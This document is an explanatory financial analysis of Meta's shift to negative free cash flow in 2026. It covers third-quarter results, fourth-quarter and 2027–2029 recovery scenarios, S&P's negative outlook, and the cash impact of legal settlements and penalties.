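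Meta has very little of this kind of revenue. Azure brings in about 25 times as much as Meta's apps earn outside advertising, though not all of Azure's revenue comes from AI.

A cloud business doesn't fully explain the difference, because Alphabet has a fast-growing one too. Alphabet had just reported its first negative free cash flow since going public in 2004, which the analyst Gil Luria called "kind of a negative milestone" (Fortune, 2026), and at least six firms cut their price targets. Alphabet had also raised its spending forecast, whereas the Associated Press noted that Microsoft did not announce a big increase.

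Amazon's shares rose even though analysts expected it to burn cash in 2026. Its revenue and cloud growth had beaten forecasts, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prepared investors by comparing the AI build-out to Amazon's early spending on cloud computing. That spending weighed on Amazon's finances for years before the cloud business produced more than half of the company's profit.

Investors seem to have accepted weak free cash flow when a company could show it had paying customers and didn't surprise them with much higher spending. Meta raised its spending forecast only slightly in July, so its main problems were the lack of paying customers and the profit miss.

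### Was the $4 billion forecast right?

In May 2026, many news outlets repeated a forecast that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would generate a combined free cash flow of about $4 billion in the third quarter. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants’ Cash Reserve Shrinks Amid $725 Billion AI Investment*, for example, took the figure from the Financial Times, which had based it on Wall Street analysts' forecasts. This would be 91% below the four companies' combined quarterly average of $45 billion since the Covid-19 pandemic began, which is coincidentally the same percentage as Meta's own drop.

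A forecast like this is sensitive to small errors. The four companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, or about $181 billion a quarter. If their third-quarter spending were 2% higher than analysts expected, the forecast $4 billion would almost disappear.

Analysts expected Meta to burn cash in the second half of the year, and its third-quarter free cash flow was indeed negative, at −$2.1 billion. For the four companies' combined free cash flow to reach $4 billion, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon would have needed to generate about $6 billion. That would have depended heavily on Microsoft, since The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reports that Alphabet's and Amazon's free cash flow has turned negative.

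In May, analysts still expected Alphabet's free cash flow to stay positive for the full year, but by late July they expected it to be negative.

The research group Epoch AI made a similar estimate by extending past trends. Operating cash flow at the four companies and Oracle was growing about 23% a year and capital spending was growing about 70%, so their combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026. On the same trends, Meta's free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of 2027, but it turned negative a year earlier.

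### What changed in October?

Meta's shares initially rose more than 5% after hours on 21 October, even though free cash flow had turned negative. Gerut reported that investors were focusing on revenue growth and the early success of Meta's new AI tools. Third-quarter revenue was $1.3 billion above expectations. The $140 billion midpoint of Meta's new capital spending forecast matched analysts' expectations.

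The gain didn't last, and the shares closed down 7% on 22 October, their worst day since July, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings*. The article attributed the fall to worries about free cash flow. Earnings of $3.83 a share had also missed forecasts, largely because of the settlement with state attorneys general.

Part of the fall reflected a wider drop in AI stocks, which ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) describes as coming amid worries that high interest rates could end the boom. The Nasdaq index fell 2.6%, so Meta did much worse than other technology companies.

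Meta also contributed to the wider fall. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026) reports that Meta's spending outlook added to worries about how companies would finance AI. GE Vernova, which makes equipment for power plants, and CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to Meta, each lost more than 10%. In July, investors had mostly asked whether Meta's spending would pay off, but by October they were also asking how Meta would fund it and what would happen to its suppliers if the money ran short.

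The new Class C stock made that question more pressing for shareholders. Jadeja (2026) noted in *Meta's Capital Raise Is Spooking Investors. What the Price Targets Say Now* that Meta had simultaneously presented them with a legal charge, negative free cash flow and a share class designed for raising capital.

Stephen Ju of the bank UBS was much more positive. He told Kiplinger that Meta was entering a "capex harvest cycle," in which three years of investment in AI models were starting to improve its ads and win users for its AI products. He thought better versions of the Muse models could push revenue in 2027 and 2028 above his forecasts. But Paul Nolte, a strategist at the wealth manager Murphy & Sylvest, told Xinhua that investors were starting to see "some holes in the AI story."

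Ju had better evidence than Meta's supporters had in July, because Meta had since released a personal agent and a model that could compete with the best. These releases showed that Meta could build good products, but most of the revenue Ju expected from them was still a forecast. Just before the results, Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would turn into returns for shareholders, according to Gerut.

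By 27 October, the shares had lost all their gains for the year, according to The Bull's *Meta Platforms Shares Fall Negative On Year* (2026). They were still about 17% higher than on 30 July, when Meta's free cash flow had been positive.

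## Can free cash flow recover?

Free cash flow could recover, but probably not in 2026 or 2027. It turned negative in the third quarter of 2026, and Meta's forecast implies a much bigger deficit in the fourth. After that, a recovery depends mostly on when Meta stops raising its capital spending, because revenue is unlikely to grow faster than spending if spending keeps rising this quickly.

### What happened in the third quarter?

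Meta reported its July to September results on 21 October 2026. The capital spending and free cash flow figures below come from Xinhua, and operating cash flow is calculated from them.

| Third quarter (July to September) | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.24 billion | $64.60 billion | +26% |
| Costs and expenses | $30.71 billion | $51.61 billion | +68% |
| Operating income | $20.54 billion | $12.99 billion | −37% |
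| Net income | $2.71 billion | $9.86 billion | +264% |
| Operating cash flow | $30.0 billion | $32.8 billion | +9% |
| Capital expenditures | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion | +80% |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | −$2.1 billion | |

Net income more than tripled only because a large tax charge had lowered it a year earlier. Operating income fell mainly because of the $9.89 billion settlement charge.

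Operating cash flow is free cash flow with capital spending added back:

−$2.12 billion + $34.91 billion = $32.79 billion

Prior (2026), in *$70 Billion Forecasting Gap Puts Meta Platforms*, gives the same $32.79 billion. That figure is also consistent with Meta's totals of $96.9 billion for the first nine months and $64.1 billion for the first half. But Prior puts free cash flow at −$1.16 billion because he subtracts only the $33.94 billion of property and equipment purchases. Meta also subtracts $0.97 billion of principal payments on finance leases.

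The 9% rise in operating cash flow is the least encouraging figure in the table for a quick recovery. As a share of revenue, operating cash flow fell from about 60% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 57% in the first quarter of 2026, 52% in the second and 51% in the third. Revenue kept growing, but operating cash flow has stayed near $32 billion a quarter all year.

Part of the reason is that running the data centers now costs more. According to Who Reports Today's *Meta Platforms (META) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026), third-quarter cost of revenue rose 45% from a year earlier, to $13.4 billion, after rising 33% in the second quarter. Some of that is depreciation, which is not a cash expense, but electricity and rented cloud capacity are. Research and development expense rose 32% from a year earlier but was $1.6 billion lower than in the second quarter, when it probably included much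 of the severance pay.

Meta's interest and other income, after subtracting costs, also fell to $13 million from $1.1 billion a year earlier. Interest on its new debt probably explains some of that drop.

### What does the forecast imply for the fourth quarter?

Meta's capital spending for the year reached $85.8 billion by the end of September. Its full-year forecast of $135 billion to $145 billion leaves $49.2 billion to $59.2 billion for October to December.

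Meta doesn't forecast operating cash flow, but it expects revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion. If it turns 50% to 55% of that into operating cash flow, the total would be $36.5 billion to $41.8 billion. Those percentages are roughly what Meta managed in the previous two quarters, plus a little for the busy holiday season. The table shows the free cash flow that would result.

| Operating cash flow | Capital spending of $49.2 billion | $54.2 billion | $59.2 billion |
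|---|---|---|---|
| $36.5 billion | −$12.7 billion | −$17.7 billion | −$22.7 billion |
| $39.1 billion | −$10.1 billion | −$15.1 billion | −$20.1 billion |
| $41.8 billion | −$7.4 billion | −$12.4 billion | −$17.4 billion |

The middle case is a deficit of about $15 billion, seven times the third quarter's deficit. It would bring free cash flow for 2026 to about −$4 billion, compared with $43.6 billion in 2025.

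Even if operating cash flow returned to 60% of revenue, its level in late 2025, it wouldn't cover Meta's capital spending. On revenue of $76 billion, it would be $45.6 billion, which is $3.6 billion less than the low end of Meta's capital spending range.

Free cash flow could still be positive if Meta spends less than it forecast. Companies sometimes underspend because a supplier delivers late or a building isn't ready for its equipment. In the middle case, Meta would have to spend about $10 billion less than the bottom of its forecast range to break even. That is possible, since even reaching the range requires a big jump in spending from the third quarter.

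However, a miss of that kind would be weak evidence of a recovery. If $10 billion of servers due in December arrived in January instead, free cash flow would be $10 billion higher in the fourth quarter and $10 billion lower in a later one.

### What has Meta said about 2027?

Meta gave no figure for 2027 capital spending with its October results. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the company expects to "continue investing aggressively." *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026) says it was still working on its 2027 budget. The next firm figure will probably come with the fourth-quarter results, which Who Reports Today expects around 27 January 2027.

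Meta expects strong revenue growth for all of 2027, helped by new AI products and by what AI does for its existing business (Yicai's *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026)). But growth has been slowing, from 33% in the first quarter of 2026 to 28% in the second and 26% in the third, and the middle of Meta's forecast implies 24% in the fourth. Each percentage applies to a larger business, so the extra revenue in dollars is still substantial.

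Some of the October evidence on advertising is encouraging. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings* (2026) reports that advertisers who followed the recommendations of Meta's AI business assistant increased their spending by 9% compared with similar businesses that didn't. Spending is a more useful measure than clicks or conversions, but businesses choose whether to follow the advice, and those already planning to expand may be the most likely to take it.

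Meta may also be able to do more with the chips it has. Susan Li said that Muse models had cut the cost of analyzing a piece of content by more than 80% in offline tests, but Meta hasn't said whether it has achieved the same savings in its live apps. If it has, it could buy fewer chips or use the spare capacity for something else, and its plans for Muse suggest it would use the capacity.

Prior reports that Li also said investments in the AI lab "will take longer to generate returns than those in our core business." Meta has to pay for training models and running free AI agents before those returns come in, so this spending is likely to hold down free cash flow in 2027 even if it eventually pays off.

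### Does renting help?

Meta is switching from buying to renting part of its capacity, which changes when the cost appears in free cash flow. If Meta builds a data center for $10 billion over two years, free cash flow is $5 billion lower in each year. If a developer builds it and Meta pays $900 million a year in rent for 20 years, free cash flow hardly changes during construction and is then $900 million lower in each year of the lease.

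Renting should therefore make free cash flow in 2027 look better than it otherwise would, but it also makes a full recovery harder because the rent continues after construction ends. Based on the earlier estimates, the leases Meta had signed but not yet started by September would cost $18 billion to $24 billion a year if they all ran at the same time.

Free cash flow could also recover while profit is still under pressure from depreciation on the servers Meta bought in 2026.

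### How large a deficit do outsiders expect?

On 30 October, the rating agency S&P kept Meta's rating at AA− but changed the outlook from stable to negative, citing "significant uncertainty" about the company's capital spending and cash flow (Tuoi Tre News' *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending* (2026)). A negative outlook means a downgrade is possible, usually within a year or two.

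S&P's forecasts are much gloomier than stock analysts'. The table combines figures from Prior with the 2027 deficit from *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn* (Rijo, 2026).

| $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, S&P | About 140 | More than 225 | 252 | More than 617 |
| Capital spending, analysts | About 140 | 210 | 227 | About 577 |
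| Cash deficit, S&P | 22 (by subtraction) | 71 | 39 | 132 |
| Cash deficit, analysts | | | Close to zero | 61 |

The two three-year deficits differ by about $71 billion. At least $40 billion of that comes from S&P expecting Meta to spend more on long-lived assets. The rest must come from S&P expecting less operating cash flow or measuring it differently.

The definition of free cash flow probably matters here. By Meta's definition, it was $11 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a $22 billion deficit for the year would require −$33 billion in the fourth quarter alone, well outside the range calculated above. S&P's measure, "free operating cash flow," seems to subtract some costs that Meta's doesn't.

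S&P is less pessimistic about Meta's business than the size of the deficit suggests. It forecasts spending of $225 billion and a deficit of $71 billion in 2027, which implies operating cash flow of about $154 billion. The same calculation for 2028 gives $213 billion, an increase of 38%. If Meta's revenue grew by only 20% that year, the company would struggle to meet even S&P's forecast.

Analysts' forecasts also depend on revenue from new products. Before the October results, 许 reported in *Meta三季报前瞻* that Savita Subramanian of Bank of America had warned about the big technology companies as a group. Their capital spending was growing about 50% a year and their revenue about 20%, and the consensus assumed that AI revenue would catch up in the second half of 2027.

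Analysts may now expect Meta to spend less in 2028 than they did before. In July, they expected it to spend $210 billion to $215 billion in 2027 and $265 billion in 2028, according to CFi.CN's *Meta资本支出或大幅上调 2027年规模将超2000亿* (2026). The newer forecast is almost the same for 2027 but $38 billion lower for 2028. The two sets of forecasts may cover different analysts. If they are comparable, expected spending growth in 2028 fell from about 25% to 8%, and that drop is a large part of the reason to hope that Meta will come close to breaking even.

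S&P has said it could lower Meta's rating if free cash flow is still negative beyond 2028 and leverage stays above 1.0. Leverage is debt, including leases, divided by a year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Rijo reports that S&P expects it to reach 1.3 by 2028, partly because of leased data centers. That level would be modest for most companies, and a one-step cut would leave Meta with a strong rating of A+.

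S&P mainly argues that Meta's ability to make money from AI is "more limited than that of its peers." Alphabet's third-quarter deficit of $9.1 billion was larger than Meta's, but Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion. Meta told Reuters that it "respectfully" disagreed. S&P is right that Meta has less direct AI revenue, though its forecast for 2028 would be very hard to reach unless the spending brought in a lot of money.

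Meta can fund deficits for some time. It had $82.45 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, enough to cover the $61 billion in deficits that analysts expect but not the $132 billion that S&P expects. It has since launched a $35 billion stock sale, part of a plan to raise up to $95 billion. If it raised the full amount, Meta would have about $177 billion before borrowing anything more. That money would give Meta time to restore its free cash flow, but would not itself count as free cash flow.

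### What would a recovery look like?

Two simple scenarios show what has to happen. Both start from 2026 revenue of about $256 billion and make the same three assumptions:

- Revenue grows 20% a year.
- Operating cash flow stays at 53% of revenue, about the level expected for 2026.
- Capital spending rises to $210 billion in 2027, as analysts expect.

The two scenarios differ only in what Meta's capital spending does next. In the first, it stays at $210 billion. In the second, it rises by 20% a year, in line with revenue growth, which gives S&P's figure of $252 billion for 2028.

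| $ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 307.4 | 368.9 | 442.7 |
| Operating cash flow | 162.9 | 195.5 | 234.6 |
| **Spending levels off:** capital spending | 210.0 | 210.0 | 210.0 |
| Free cash flow | −47.1 | −14.5 | +24.6 |
| **Spending keeps growing:** capital spending | 210.0 | 252.0 | 302.4 |
| Free cash flow | −47.1 | −56.5 | −67.8 |

If spending levels off, free cash flow turns positive in 2029. If spending grows as fast as revenue, at 20% a year, the deficit grows at the same rate and free cash flow stays negative.

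Recovery depends most on how fast capital spending grows after 2027. Slower revenue growth of 15% would delay recovery in the first scenario by a year, to 2030. Even with 25% growth, the second scenario would still have a deficit of $37 billion in 2029. If operating cash flow fell to 48% of revenue, the first scenario would just about break even in 2029. A drop that large is plausible, because rent on leases Meta has already signed could take 4% or 5% of revenue by then.

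For free cash flow to recover in 2027, Meta would have to change its plans much more sharply. It would have to keep capital spending below about $163 billion, which is only 16% more than the midpoint of the 2026 forecast and $47 billion less than analysts expect.

Leveling off may be easier than it sounds, because Meta's computing capacity can keep growing while its spending stays flat. In 2029, Meta would be retiring servers it bought around 2023 and 2024, when its capital spending was less than $40 billion a year. If it were still spending $210 billion a year, it would add far more computing power than it removed. Meta is also waiting to decide how many chips to buy for 2028 onward, so it has some freedom to slow down.

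But Meta would have to want to spend less. Mark Zuckerberg hopes that billions of people will use Muse, and Meta's rivals show few signs of stopping their own spending. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion, but billions in settlements*, cites a forecast that capital spending on technology infrastructure will rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's new products succeed, the company will have more revenue but also more reasons to keep building. The second scenario could therefore result from either success or failure, and shareholders would feel very differently about each.

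### How much cash will the legal cases take?

Legal payments lower operating cash flow, so they would increase the deficits above. Two notable cases affect profit and cash at different times.

In August, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general over teenagers' mental health and social media. It charged $9.89 billion against third-quarter profit, but its payments over the next decade could reach about $18.59 billion. Much of the difference is probably the part that depends on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. If they do, Meta may have to record another charge.

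Meta seems to have paid very little of the settlement by September. Net income of $9.9 billion plus roughly $14 billion of depreciation and share-based pay comes to about $24 billion, $9 billion less than operating cash flow. An unpaid charge of $9.89 billion would explain most of that gap, although taxes and the timing of other bills also affect it. So the settlement explains the fall in third-quarter profit but probably not the negative free cash flow.

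If Meta paid the maximum in ten equal annual installments, it would pay about $1.9 billion a year, which its business generates in a little over five days. Tax deductions won't reduce that much. Gerut puts earnings at $7.40 a share without the charge and $3.83 with it, which implies that the charge cost shareholders about $9.2 billion after tax. Meta therefore expected to save about $0.7 billion in tax, compared with $2.1 billion if it could deduct the full charge at the federal rate.

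New Mexico's $25 billion penalty is a much bigger threat to free cash flow in any single year. It arose from Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data and is separate from the state's child safety case. A jury found that Meta had willfully broken state consumer law 43,899,725 times, according to EconoTimes' *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct* (2026). At up to $5,000 per violation, the total came to $219 billion, which Judge Francis Mathew cut to $25 billion, as Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. That is about $570 per violation.

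Meta expects to win on appeal (The Dispute Index, *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty*, 2026), and no court appears to have ruled on an appeal by early December. Courts often require a company to post a bond or other security while it appeals, which could tie up some of Meta's cash or credit.

PPC Land reported in October that Meta's quarterly filing includes a reserve for the penalty. If Meta recorded the reserve in the third quarter, it can't cover most of the penalty, because that quarter's administrative expenses, excluding the settlement, were only $5.0 billion. In that case, if Meta lost the appeal, it would have to record a further charge of at least $20 billion as well as pay the penalty.

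The penalty grows by 15% a year until Meta pays, a much higher rate than Meta pays to borrow. If the interest is simple, that adds $3.75 billion a year. If Meta lost and paid in October 2029, it would owe about $36 billion, which would turn the first scenario's $24.6 billion of free cash flow that year into a deficit of nearly $12 billion.
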